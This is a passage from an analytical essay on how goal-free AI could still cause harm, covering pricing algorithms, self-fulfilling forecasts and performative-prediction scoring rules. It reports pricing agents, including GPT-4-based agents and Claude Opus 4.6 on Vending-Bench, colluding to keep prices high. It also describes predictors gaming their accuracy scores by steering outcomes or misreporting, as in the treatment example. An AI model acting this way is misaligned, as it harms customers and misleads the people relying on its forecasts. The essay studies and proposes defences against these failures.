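Gode and Sunder concluded that the high efficiency came mainly from the discipline the market imposed on the traders, and that "learning, intelligence, or profit motivation is not necessary".

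### What survives the criticism

The claim about prices has held up least well. In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed that the average price among random traders can be far from the equilibrium price when the supply and demand curves are not symmetrical. They also showed that probability theory predicts the size of the gap.

Suppose every seller has a cost of $50, every buyer values the good at $100, and there are more sellers than buyers. Ordinary sellers would undercut one another until the price was close to $50. Random sellers ask between $50 and $200 and random buyers bid between zero and $100, so deals can only happen between $50 and $100. If offers meet in pairs, the average price is $75. Gode and Sunder's supply and demand curves were balanced enough that random offers alone produced prices centred on the competitive price. When Cliff and Bruten gave their own random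 traders a simple form of learning, the results were significantly closer to those of human traders.

Random traders' prices also don't settle down as people's do. Gjerstad and Shachat's *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* reports that prices within a trading period had a median standard deviation of 8.53 among simulated random traders and 1.70 among people. The random traders' prices tend to narrow during a period, but the next period starts with the full spread again because these traders don't learn.

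Neither criticism undermines the claim of efficiency. In the example with the $50 sellers and $100 buyers, every deal creates a gain of $50 whatever the price, so a market can be perfectly efficient even when its prices are badly wrong.

Gjerstad and Shachat also argue, more importantly here, that the ban on losses describes the traders, who take part only in deals that leave them no worse off. Gode and Sunder described the ban as a budget constraint, part of the market's rules. But no real market could enforce it, because the organizers do not know how much a buyer values the goods and have no reason to stop her from bringing more money than that. If the ban describes the traders, the efficiency comes partly from their own rationality, which Gode and Sunder claimed to have removed.

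They seem right about this. A trader who refuses to lose money prefers one outcome to another, so the random traders are not quite goal-free. But this preference is very small and concerns only the trader's own deals. No trader aims to maximize the total gains of all twelve, or could calculate how to do so. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a group can reach a result no member aims at, and weaker evidence that it can do so when no member has any aims.

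The details of the auction also matter more than the original paper suggested. In Gode and Sunder's market, each deal cancelled all the other offers, and the traders drew new ones. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes this feature and finds that banning losses is then no longer enough to make the market efficient, and that learning helps a great deal. Random traders do well only under rules that people designed to give them many fresh chances.

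### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

An efficient market is not a danger, but pricing programs can also reach results that harm customers. The main worry is collusion, in which rivals keep prices above the competitive level and punish anyone who undercuts the others.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple learning programs compete in a simulated market. In the basic version there were two. Each program kept a table with its estimate of the long-run profit from each of fifteen prices, given the prices that both had charged in the previous round. After each round it updated one entry:

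new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + δ × best entry in the new situation)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ, set to 0.95, is the weight it gives to the next round. At first the programs mostly tried prices at random, and later they mostly chose the price with the highest entry. Nobody instructed them to collude, and they could communicate only through their prices.

The goods cost 1 to produce. Competition would have led to a price of about 1.47, and a cartel would have charged about 1.92. The programs usually charged a price in between and earned roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit a cartel would have made.

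High prices alone would be weak evidence of collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn how to compete. So the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and over the next several rounds both prices climbed back to about where they had been. Such punishment usually made undercutting unprofitable, which is also how human cartels hold together.

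The learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, however. A shop that changed its prices every hour would need 57 years to get through 500,000 rounds. Calvano and colleagues reply that firms can train such programs in simulation before using them. But a program that has learned to cooperate with one partner may face a very different one in the real market. In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) examined how the algorithm works and saw no immediate reason for alarm.

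*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence from a real market, German petrol stations. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted pricing software, and only after about a year, roughly as one would expect if the programs had to learn. But the researchers could not see the software, so they inferred when each station had adopted it from changes in the station's pricing.

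Language models can set prices above the competitive level without long training on the task. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer told pricing agents built on GPT-4 to seek long-run profit, without mentioning collusion. The agents' prices rose above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. Small changes in the instructions' wording affected how high prices went. In their written plans, the agents expressed concern about avoiding price wars.

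*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) put language models in the kind of auction Gode and Sunder used. Sellers colluded more when they could message one another, and some models colluded more readily than others. *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) describes a vending-machine simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance. The model proposed common prices to its competitors and expressed pleasure when they agreed.

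All these programs have profit as a goal, but they differ in whether they also aim to collude. Claude did, in order to make more money, and a person who behaved this way would be a price-fixer. The agents built on GPT-4 are harder to classify, since an agent that tries to avoid a price war has some idea of what its rival will do. The programs of Calvano and colleagues only adjusted numbers in a table according to their own profit, and nothing in the table represented an agreement or a rival with its own interests. The clearest cases of unintended collusion therefore come from the least capable programs.

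### High prices from a mistaken model

Prices can rise even when the programs do not model any rival. Many pricing systems estimate how a firm's sales depend on its own price and leave out competitors' prices. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015) studied two such sellers in *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition*. Depending on what the sellers knew and how they made their estimates, prices settled at the competitive level, at the level a cartel would choose, or at another level that depended on the starting prices.

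Suppose two firms have no costs, and each one's sales are

12 − 2 × own price + rival's price.

Under competition both charge $4, sell 8 units and earn $32. A cartel would charge $6, sell 6 units through each firm and earn $36 for each. Now let each firm fit a straight line to its own past prices and sales. If the two firms change their prices independently, each finds that a $1 increase costs it 2 units, which is correct. If their prices happen to move together, a $1 increase seems to cost only 1 unit, because the rival's simultaneous increase sends some customers back. Customers then seem less sensitive to price than they are, so each firm charges more. When r is the correlation between the firms' price changes, and the changes are equally large on average, both firms settle at

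12 / (3 − r),

which is $4 when r is 0, $4.80 when it is one half and $6 when it is 1.

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) found in *Algorithmic Collusion* that this correlation can arise by itself. Their programs experimented with prices, favouring those that had done well or that they had not tried enough. When random changes in demand were small, the programs tended to run similar experiments at the same time, and prices ended above the competitive level. When the changes were large, the experiments diverged and prices became competitive. Neither program punished undercutting or had any record of the other's prices.

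### How dangerous is this?

High prices only partly meet the three tests for goal-like danger. In the experiments by Calvano and colleagues, a price picked at random would probably have been high, because thirteen of the fifteen available prices were above the competitive level. The retaliation and recovery are much less likely to be due to chance, and they appeared in run after run, although each run began with random experiments. When more firms took part, prices were lower but still high. A ban on price-fixing agreements might not stop the high prices, because the programs had made no agreement, but a price cap would, because the programs had no way to avoid it. Human sellers, by contrast, may respond to a cap by moving to a black market or lowering the quality of their goods.

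The high prices in the mistaken-model case are more fragile. They can depend on the starting point, and they disappear if the firms experiment with prices at different times or if one firm adds its rival's price to its model.

Either way, customers pay too much, but the harm is limited because people can still inspect the programs and switch them off. Collusion of this kind is a mild counterexample to reading C, the claim that nothing steers towards harm without a goal. It does not count against reading A, which is about a single AI system, because collusion takes at least two sellers.

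Reading B is about a world in which all AI systems are goal-free, so whether a market example applies to it depends on whether an AI system or a person pursues the profit. The programs of Calvano and colleagues pursue profit themselves, so they would not exist in such a world. But the mistaken-model case needs only a system that forecasts sales at each price. That system can be goal-free, and a manager who wants an ordinary profit can use the forecast to set the price. If two firms do this and their prices move together, customers pay cartel prices even though no AI system has a goal and neither manager has thought of colluding. This is a counterexample to the part of reading B that matters to customers, though overcharging falls far short of losing control.

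The managers may also never find out, because their data support the forecast. When both prices move together, the fitted line predicts that a firm will sell 12 − p units at price p. At $6 it predicts 6 units, and the firm sells 6. The forecast would be wrong if one firm changed its price alone, but neither firm does so as long as both managers rely on the forecast.

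## How can a prediction bring about what it predicts?

The pricing managers' forecast is accurate only because both of them act on it. The American sociologist Robert Merton named this pattern the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. According to the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), he meant a false belief that changes people's behaviour in a way that "makes the originally false conception come true". He applied the idea mainly to racial discrimination, but he illustrated it with a made-up story about a bank.

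In the story, the bank is flourishing until a rumour spreads in 1932 that it cannot pay its depositors. Like any bank, it has lent out much of their money, so it can repay only some of them on any given day. Those who believe the rumour rush to withdraw their savings before the others do, and the rush ruins the bank. Nobody in the queue wants the bank to fail, but each person is acting sensibly, since anyone who stays at home may lose their savings.

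A forecast can also defeat itself. In *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, Harel (2026) retells a standard example in which an economist predicts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. The farmers believe the forecast and use their land for something else, so the glut never comes. The rumour and the wheat forecast are both performative predictions, meaning that publishing them changes the probability of what they predict.

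Whether a forecast fulfils or defeats itself depends on how people respond to one another. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect most others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, while drivers who avoid a road because they expect a traffic jam are hermits.

### Can a published forecast be correct?

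A published forecast can be correct even if publishing it changes the outcome. In 1954 Herbert Simon showed this for polls that influence an election, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani separately showed it for the price of a commodity. Their results refute the argument that a forecaster who allows for the forecast's effect must keep revising it forever, because each revised forecast would have a different effect.

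Their argument is easiest to see on a graph, with the published probability along the bottom and the resulting true probability up the side, both running from 0 to 1. On the diagonal from bottom left to top right, the two are equal, so the forecast is correct. A curve shows the true probability that results when the public responds to each possible forecast. Because no probability is less than 0 or more than 1, the curve can't start below the diagonal or end above it. If the curve has no breaks, it must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere. A forecast where they meet is called a fixed point, meaning that it is correct once we count its own effect. Brouwer's theorem, a result in topology, extends the argument to forecasts of many quantities at once.

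The argument needs the curve to be unbroken. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give an example without a fixed point, which we can picture as a forecast of traffic on a bridge. If the published chance of a jam is one half or more, every driver stays away and there is no jam. If it is less than one half, they all come and there is one. No forecast is correct, and a forecaster who always publishes what happened last time will alternate between 0 and 1 forever. (Votes come in whole numbers, so Simon's curve isn't strictly unbroken either. But if a million voters react in slightly different ways, the steps in the curve are too small to matter.)

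Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that public prediction is not much harder than private prediction, in which the forecaster keeps the result secret. Palacio-Vera is less optimistic, because a forecaster can find the fixed point only by knowing the whole response curve, including how far people will believe the forecast, and may never learn that curve.

Trackers can also produce more than one fixed point, because their curve rises from left to right and can cross the diagonal several times. Hermits produce a falling curve, which can cross it only once.

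### A forecast of bank runs

Suppose an agency publishes the probability q that a bank of a certain type will suffer a run. It does this in rounds, each with a new group of 1,000 similar banks. Depositors take no notice of a published probability up to 0.3, and 10 per cent of the banks suffer runs for other reasons. Above 0.3 more and more depositors take fright, and from 0.7 upwards almost every bank has a run. The true probability f(q) is

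- 0.10 if q is at most 0.3;
- 0.10 + 2.225 × (q − 0.3) if q is between 0.3 and 0.7;
- 0.99 if q is at least 0.7.

The middle stretch rises by 0.89 over a distance of 0.4, so its slope is 2.225. The curve meets the diagonal at three fixed points. Two of them, 0.10 and 0.99, are on the flat stretches. We find the third by solving q = 0.10 + 2.225 × (q − 0.3), which gives q = 0.5675/1.225, or about 0.463.

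Now let the agency retrain its model after each round, so that it publishes the frequency of runs it has just observed. If it starts at 0.45, its forecasts are

0.45, 0.43, 0.40, 0.32, 0.14, 0.10,

and they stay at 0.10. If it starts at 0.48, they are

0.48, 0.50, 0.55, 0.65, 0.87, 0.99,

and they stay at 0.99. Between 0.3 and 0.7, each round multiplies the distance from 0.463 by 2.225, so forecasts on either side move away from it faster and faster.

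The first forecast might come from old records. If 45 per cent of the banks in those records had runs, about 100 banks will have one in each later round, but if 48 per cent did, about 990 will. The agency's program only copies the last frequency it observed, and would do the same whether runs became more or less common. Neither the program nor the depositors chose the outcome. In both cases the agency's forecasts match what happens, so it ends up with an excellent record.

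### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two standards for performative prediction. A performatively stable model has the smallest error of any model on the outcomes that its own use produces, so retraining on those outcomes leaves it unchanged. A performatively optimal model has the smallest error when we judge each possible model by the outcomes that it would produce.

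They illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 70 per cent, plus one fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50 per cent. A forecast of 75 per cent is stable, because it makes the true chance 70 + 5 = 75 per cent. But the optimal forecast, judged by average squared error, is about 83 per cent, even though it makes the true chance only about 77 per cent. Exaggerating the forecast makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds.

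In the bank example, all three fixed points are stable in this sense, including 0.463, although retraining leads away from it after the slightest disturbance. Only 0.99 is optimal. Its average squared error is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, compared with 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 for the forecast of 0.10. Near-certain disasters are easy to predict. The error in these definitions is the forecaster's, and neither definition counts what happens to the depositors. (Whether training would push a predictor towards the optimal forecast is a separate matter.)

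Perdomo and colleagues also prove when retraining must settle on a single stable model. The condition is

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how much the outcomes shift when the model changes a little, γ is a lower limit on how sharply the error measure curves, and β is an upper limit on how quickly its gradient changes. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that the slope of the response curve stays between −1 and 1. When this holds, each round of retraining brings any two starting forecasts closer together, and they converge.

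The slope of 2.225 does not meet this condition. Retraining still converges in the bank example, but the value it converges to depends on the first prediction. Suppose a government deposit guarantee calms people, so that the true probability rises only from 0.10 to 0.30 over the same range. The slope is then 0.5, and the only fixed point is 0.10. An agency that first published 0.99 would observe 0.30, publish that, and then observe 0.10.

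Perdomo and colleagues also give a limit on how far apart stable and optimal models can be, under somewhat different conditions. For the original bank example, their formula allows a gap of up to 4.45, which rules out nothing, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic later warned in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that stable models can be far from optimal, and developed ways to look for the optimal one directly. Those methods are useful to a firm that wants small errors, but in the bank example they would lead to 0.99.

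### How bad can a correct forecast be?

A forecast can bring about the worst possible outcome and still be correct, even if people respond to it only slightly perversely. Suppose a mayor can give the fire service anything from nothing to £2 million, and plans to give £1 million. She likes to prove forecasters wrong, so she gives £1 less than the published forecast whenever she can. The only forecast that can come true is zero, because she can't give less than that. If she gave £1 more whenever she could, the only correct forecast would be £2 million. Her original plan doesn't affect the result in either case.

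Retraining would take a million years to reach zero if the forecaster started at £1 million, because copying each year's result would lower the figure by only £1 a year. But a more capable predictor could search for a forecast that would come true and publish zero in the first year.

The reason such a small push can matter so much is that the mayor's response curve runs almost along the diagonal. If the response is a straight line f(q) = a + bq, the fixed point is

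a / (1 − b),

so a small change in a moves the fixed point by 1/(1 − b) times as much. When b is 0.2, the change grows by a quarter. When b is 0.99, it grows a hundredfold.

Most real responses are probably much weaker than the mayor's. A city normally sets its fire budget by arguing about fire engines and wages, and a forecast changes it little, if at all. The worry is more realistic when a forecast gives people a reason to do something completely different. Suppose a theatre manager asks a predictor she trusts how many tickets she will sell next season. If the answer is none, she may cancel the season, which makes the answer correct. If the answer had been 12,000, she might have gone ahead with the season and sold that many.

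### Medical models that look accurate

Hospitals use models to predict how patients will fare, and doctors sometimes reserve a scarce or burdensome treatment for those with the best prospects. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model used this way can harm patients and still seem to work well.

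In their main example, which is hypothetical, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with slow-growing tumours tend to live longer, so the centre decides to treat only them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is now withholding it from the patients who would benefit more.

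Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone received radiotherapy, 60 of the slow-growing group and 40 of the fast-growing group survived for six months. Under the new policy, 60 of the slow-growing group still survive that long, because they still receive radiotherapy, but only 20 of the fast-growing group do.

The usual measure of such a model is the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting a tie as half. Here the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the patients the model marked as poor prospects are dying sooner. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that if a treatment harms no one, and doctors give it only to patients with good predictions, the AUC never falls below what it was when they treated everyone or no one. This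 holds whether the model was good or bad to begin with.

Whether a rising AUC is a bad sign depends on the centre's old treatment policy. If the centre had treated nobody before, a rise would mean that the patients it now treats are living longer.

A check of calibration, which compares predicted probabilities with actual frequencies, would reveal the problem in the cancer example. The model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40 per cent chance of survival, and only 20 per cent survived. But many hospitals would respond by retraining the model. The new model would predict 20 per cent, the centre would go on withholding radiotherapy, and 20 per cent would survive. Every later check would confirm that forecast. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has changed no outcomes. This holds for the retrained model because the centre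 was already withholding radiotherapy from these patients when it was deployed.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar hypothetical case with a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers the machine only to patients with at least a 10 per cent predicted chance of survival, and its model predicts a lower chance for some stem-cell transplant patients. These patients fare worse without the machine. The machine may later improve enough to save many such patients, but the hospital won't find out because it never uses the machine on them.

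The loss of information matters even when a prediction doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* separates "transformative" prophecies, which change the patient's outcome, from "operative" ones, which change only how that outcome comes about. If a prediction of death leads doctors to withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the death is no evidence that the prediction was right, because it looks the same in the records as a death that the withdrawal caused. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that a system learning from its own results should give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions have influenced. This would help, but it would leave less data to learn from.

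Van Amsterdam and colleagues used theory and simulation, with no patient data, so none of this shows how often patients are harmed. In their simulations, harmful models kept or improved their AUC, sometimes by more than 0.1, under quite ordinary treatment effects. In a 2023 preprint of the paper, they explain that the harm is hard to measure in practice because if survival changes after a hospital adopts a model, something else may have changed at the same time. They recommend trials that give the model to randomly chosen caregivers, withhold it from others, and compare how the patients fare.

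### Warnings that prevent what they predict

The same mechanism can save lives. Doctors give cholesterol-lowering drugs to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack. Suppose a model assigns a 30 per cent risk to 100 people and a 10 per cent risk to another 100, and the drug prevents ten heart attacks in the first group. Preventing them lowers the model's AUC from 0.66 to 0.60. A hospital that withdrew the model because its accuracy had fallen would no longer prevent those ten heart attacks.

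A successful warning can therefore look like a mistake. It also creates a conflict between being correct and being useful. Suppose an outbreak of disease will close the schools with probability 0.8 if nobody expects it, and people take more precautions the higher the published probability q, so that the true probability is

0.8 − 0.6q.

If the health office publishes its private estimate of 0.8, the true probability drops to 0.32. Repeatedly retraining on the observed frequencies gives forecasts of 0.8, 0.32, 0.61, 0.44, 0.54 and so on, settling at 0.5, the only fixed point. Publishing 0.8 would prevent more outbreaks than publishing the correct forecast of 0.5, but the health office could not exaggerate for long because people would notice that most of the predicted closures never happened.

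The people in this example and the depositors all want to avoid the harm, but their precautions affect everyone else differently. Someone who stays at home with a cough makes the outbreak less likely, while a depositor who withdraws her savings makes the run more likely. A forecaster who predicts these events will therefore reduce the first danger and increase the second, even with no interest in either outcome.

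### Applying the tests to predictions

The bank example easily passes the test of improbability. If each of 1,000 banks had an independent 10 per cent chance of a run, a round would almost never have more than 150 runs, let alone 990.

It does less well on starting points. A fixed point may not attract other forecasts, and the agency reaches 0.463 only by starting there. The disaster at 0.99 does attract them: if first forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 54 per cent lead to it. We can therefore predict the outcome only if we know which side of 0.463 the first forecast is on. Real agencies don't choose that forecast at random. One that had watched the banks before publishing anything would have seen runs at 10 per cent of them and started at 0.10, which is safe. It would take a panic, or a serious error in the data, to push the forecast past 0.463.

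The process is fairly easy to stop. A regulator could guarantee deposits or forbid the agency to publish. The agency could even end the runs by publishing 0.10 once, if depositors believed it, although that forecast would look absurd against its own records. The agency's program has no means of getting round these measures. The medical case is more worrying because the usual precaution is to monitor accuracy, and the harmful model passes that check. When van Amsterdam and colleagues wrote their preprint, American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring such models centred on predictive performance. A randomized trial would stop the harm, but someone would have to suspect a problem before paying for one.

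So self-fulfilling predictions are another counterexample to reading C, the claim that nothing steers towards harm without a goal. Like the pricing forecasts, they also count in a limited way against reading B, which is about a world of goal-free AI. The harm is real, but people can still stop it. They come closer than markets or evolution to the case in reading A, a single AI system, because one predictor is enough. Even so, it is mostly the depositors who cause a bank run, and a predictor could not cause one if nobody acted on its forecasts.

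Self-fulfilling predictions undermine one part of the case for goal-free AI. In the tumour-scan example, the evidence determined the best answer, so the program had nothing left to choose. When a forecast has several fixed points, the evidence leaves several answers open, and each would be correct. An agency that knew the whole response curve could publish 0.10 or 0.99 and be right either way, so something besides accuracy has to decide between them. LawZero has proposed a rule for this choice. Without one, the choice may depend on an accident of the training data or on how the trainers score the predictor.

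## Does rewarding accuracy teach a predictor to steer?

Trainers usually score a predictor with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the best average score to a forecaster who reports the true probability. A common one is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and what happened, where lower is better. A weather service that gives a 70 per cent chance of rain scores 0.3² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry. The logarithmic score from the tumour example is also proper, and AI companies use it to train language models on text.

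If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the average Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right measures the forecaster's error and is zero when p equals q. The second measures how unpredictable the event is. It is 0.25 for a fair coin toss, and skill can't reduce it. As long as the forecast can't change q, the forecaster can reduce only the first term, so the honest forecast is the best one.

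A performative prediction changes q, so the forecaster can improve its score either by estimating q better or by making the outcome easier to predict.

### A better score in a more predictable world

At a fixed point the error is zero and only p(1 − p) remains, so the bank agency scored better at 0.99 (0.0099) than at 0.10 (0.09), although both forecasts were correct.

The rule favours near-certainty, whether of harm or of safety. If the two fixed points had been 0.01 and 0.90, the calm world would have had the better score.

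Switching to another proper scoring rule does not help much. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when an event has two possible outcomes, the fixed point with the best score is always the one with the highest or lowest probability. For any given forecast, the average penalty changes along a straight line as the true probability goes from 0 to 1. An honest forecaster always gets the lowest of these lines, and together the lowest parts of the lines trace out a dome. A fixed point between two others therefore has a higher average penalty than at least one of them.

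Trainers could change the scoring rule to favor forecasts that prevent bank runs, for example by taking 0.1 off the agency's penalty for every bank that survives. The rule is still proper, because the bonus depends only on what happens to the bank, and the forecast of 0.10 now has the lower expected penalty (0 against 0.0089). But this gives the agency's program a reason to prefer fewer bank runs, which is a goal. The trainers would also need to work out a suitable preference for every other question.

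### Why a slightly false forecast can score best

The pull towards predictable worlds also distorts forecasts when there is only one fixed point, as in the coin example of Perdomo and colleagues. Let f(p) be the true probability that results from publishing p. The average Brier score is then

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)),

and its slope as p changes is

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p).

Here f′(p) is the forecast's influence, or how much the true probability changes for each unit of change in the forecast. The first term pulls the forecast towards the truth and is zero at a fixed point, which leaves f′(p)(1 − 2p). Unless the forecast has no influence or p is one half, this slope is not zero, so some nearby forecast scores better than the honest one. For a small misreport, the penalty for inaccuracy is proportional to the square of its size, while the gain from predictability is proportional to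 its size.

Suppose a review site publishes the chance that a new restaurant will close within a year, and each percentage point added to the forecast puts off enough diners to raise the true chance by 0.2 points. For one restaurant, the honest forecast is 30 per cent, but the best-scoring forecast is about 23 per cent, which lowers the true chance to about 29 per cent. For a weaker restaurant, the honest forecast is 70 per cent, but the best-scoring one is about 77 per cent, which raises the true chance to about 71 per cent. The site therefore gets a better score by understating the stronger restaurant's risk of closing and overstating the weaker one's.

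If the forecast had more influence, with each point in it moving the true chance by 0.6 points, the best-scoring forecast for the first restaurant would be zero, even though its true chance of closing would then be 12 per cent.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such distortions are normal. For every proper scoring rule, there are situations with a single fixed point in which another forecast scores better. If we draw a smooth response curve at random from a broad family, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is a fixed point is zero, leaving aside forecasts of complete certainty.

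They also give an upper bound on the error. With the Brier score and two outcomes, the error is at most the forecast's greatest possible influence multiplied by the forecast's distance from one half. That distance is never more than 0.5, so an influence of 0.2 allows an error of at most 10 percentage points. The researchers also simulated events with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen responses. In the 948 runs that finished, the average error was 0.10, measured as the straight-line distance between the reported probabilities and the true ones. The random responses gave the forecaster a lot of influence, probably more than most real forecasters have, so the figure is a poor guide to the size of errors in practice.

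For events with two outcomes, trainers can make the error as small as they like through their choice of scoring rule, but the rule has to be very lopsided. Suppose each percentage point in the forecast can move the event's probability by half a point, and the trainers want an error below one point. With the exponential type of rule that Oesterheld and colleagues construct, the penalty for a small misreport would have to be about 4,000 times as large near two-thirds as near one half. A predictor trained this way might be much worse at forecasting events with even odds. Every rule that can keep the error small enough is lopsided in this way. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error as small as trainers like.

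### Removing the incentive

If unpredictability causes the trouble, trainers could try to leave it out of the score. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, propose scoring only the error, (p − q)². Trainers don't know q, but they can estimate it if they observe several outcomes under the same forecast. When n cases produce an observed frequency of p̂, the penalty is

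(p̂ − p)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1),

where the second part corrects for luck in the sample. On average this equals the squared error. An agency that forecasts 0.10 for 1,000 banks and sees 100 runs gets a penalty of almost exactly zero, and so does one that forecasts 0.99 and sees 990.

The method removes the reward for causing bank runs, but it rewards the two forecasts equally, so it does not protect the depositors. It also needs at least two outcomes for each forecast, which rules out one-off events such as a particular election.

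Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each action that people might take in response. A traffic forecaster would estimate the chance of a jam if drivers used the bridge, and the chance if they used the tunnel. If the forecasts can affect traffic only through drivers' choice of route, they can't change the chance of a jam once that choice is fixed.

But the predictor can still influence which action people take. The following medical example is adapted from one that the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm gave in 2010. Treatment A cures half of all patients and treatment B cures a quarter. If the predictor reports both rates honestly, the doctor chooses A, and the predictor's average Brier score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it reports instead that A cures only 20 per cent, the doctor chooses B, and the predictor's score improves to 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. Its forecast for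 B is correct, and its false forecast for A is never scored because nobody receives A.

Trainers could avoid this by rewarding the predictor when patients recover, but they would then need to specify how good each outcome is, and the predictor would have a goal. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes making two or more predictors compete instead. Each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. If one predictor steers the doctor towards a case that is easier to predict, the case is easier for the others too, so steering doesn't raise its score.

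Suppose both predictors report that A cures 20 per cent of patients. The doctor chooses B, and each predictor scores zero. Now suppose one of them switches to the true figure of 50 per cent. If the doctor goes by the more hopeful forecast for each treatment, she chooses A. The average penalty is then 0.25 for the honest predictor and 0.25 + 0.3² = 0.34 for the other, so switching to the true figure raises the honest predictor's score from zero to 0.09.

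Hudson proves that when all the predictors know the true probabilities, this kind of competition makes them report honestly on the best action and leads the decision-maker to choose it. He also proves that among scoring rules that don't treat some outcomes as better than others, only zero-sum rules, where one predictor's gain is always another's loss, have this effect. These incentives for honesty are therefore unlikely to arise by accident.

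Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks that advised a simulated user on eight possible actions. When training rewarded accuracy and included the effect of the forecasts on the user's choice, the networks became more accurate about the actions the user chose but less accurate across all eight, and the user's benefit soon stopped growing. Under competitive training, accuracy across all the actions and the user's benefit both kept improving. Competition also removed manipulation that a network had already learned. These results are encouraging, but they come from a toy experiment, and Hudson leaves open how far the theorems hold for predictors with different information.

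Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, accepts that forecasts influence people and tries to remove the predictor's choice between fixed points. His predictor reports a set of probabilities. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could come true if readers adopted some part of the set and acted on it. Several sets may meet this condition, and the predictor must report the smallest, which Heitzig proves always exists.

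We can build the set from the bottom up, starting with what happens if the predictor gives no answer. In the bank example, 10 per cent of banks then suffer runs. Announcing 0.10 leaves the figure at 0.10, so the smallest set contains only that number, and the agency publishes it. This result is good, but it depends on the starting point. If a panic had already raised the figure to 0.48, a version of the method that reports ranges would give 0.48 to 0.99. A range that wide would at least show how much the outcome depends on the readers.

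The method is a rule for choosing an answer, and it can't simply replace the Brier score in training. Heitzig notes that it is hard to design a proper scoring rule that rewards people or programs for reporting the right set. A scaffold could instead compute the set by asking the predictor what would happen after each possible announcement, but the predictor would need to answer those questions without bias.

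### Three ways to train for accuracy

A predictor will learn to give the best-scoring forecast only if its training responds to the effects of its forecasts. Most modern predictors learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to a model's internal numbers in whatever direction reduces the penalty. Whether training responds to a forecast's effects therefore depends on which parts of the slope, 2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p), affect these changes.

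The simplest case is training on a fixed set of old records. If 45 per cent of the banks in the records had runs, the slope is 2(p − 0.45), and the 0.45 stays the same whatever the model forecasts. The outcomes were settled before training began, so the model can't improve its score by changing them. The slope therefore has no f′(p) term, and training gives the model no information about the effects of its forecasts.

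Hudson points out that a model trained only on historical data could still take the effects of its forecasts into account once it is in use and can detect them. It might, for example, have learned to search for the answer it predicts will score best. On old records, that search would lead to the honest forecast, so training would neither favour this method over simpler ones nor remove it.

In the second case, the trainers retrain the model on data gathered after deployment, as the bank agency did. The average slope is now 2(p − f(p)). The outcomes depend on the forecast, but each round of training treats them as fixed, so the second term is still missing.

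Training of this kind moves a forecast towards a fixed point, but not necessarily the one with the best score. If the restaurant forecaster started at its best-scoring answer of 23 per cent, 29 per cent of such restaurants would close. Training would then raise the forecast until it reached the honest 30 per cent, even though the score there is slightly worse. Similarly, the agency that started at 0.45 ended at 0.10, although 0.99 would have scored far better.

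In the third case, training optimizes the score with the prediction's own effect included, so both terms of the slope matter. Engineers can do this deliberately, by estimating how people respond and using the estimate in training. It can also happen through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different answers and makes those that scored well more likely. Suppose the agency's program publishes 0.10 in some rounds and 0.99 in others. Forecasts of 0.99 get a lower average penalty, so the program shifts towards 0.99 without needing any theory of how depositors behave.

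The second and third cases are easy to confuse because both use new data and reward accuracy. Ordinary retraining changes the model based on which forecast would have fitted the outcome that occurred, whereas reinforcement learning changes it based on which forecast was followed by the better score.

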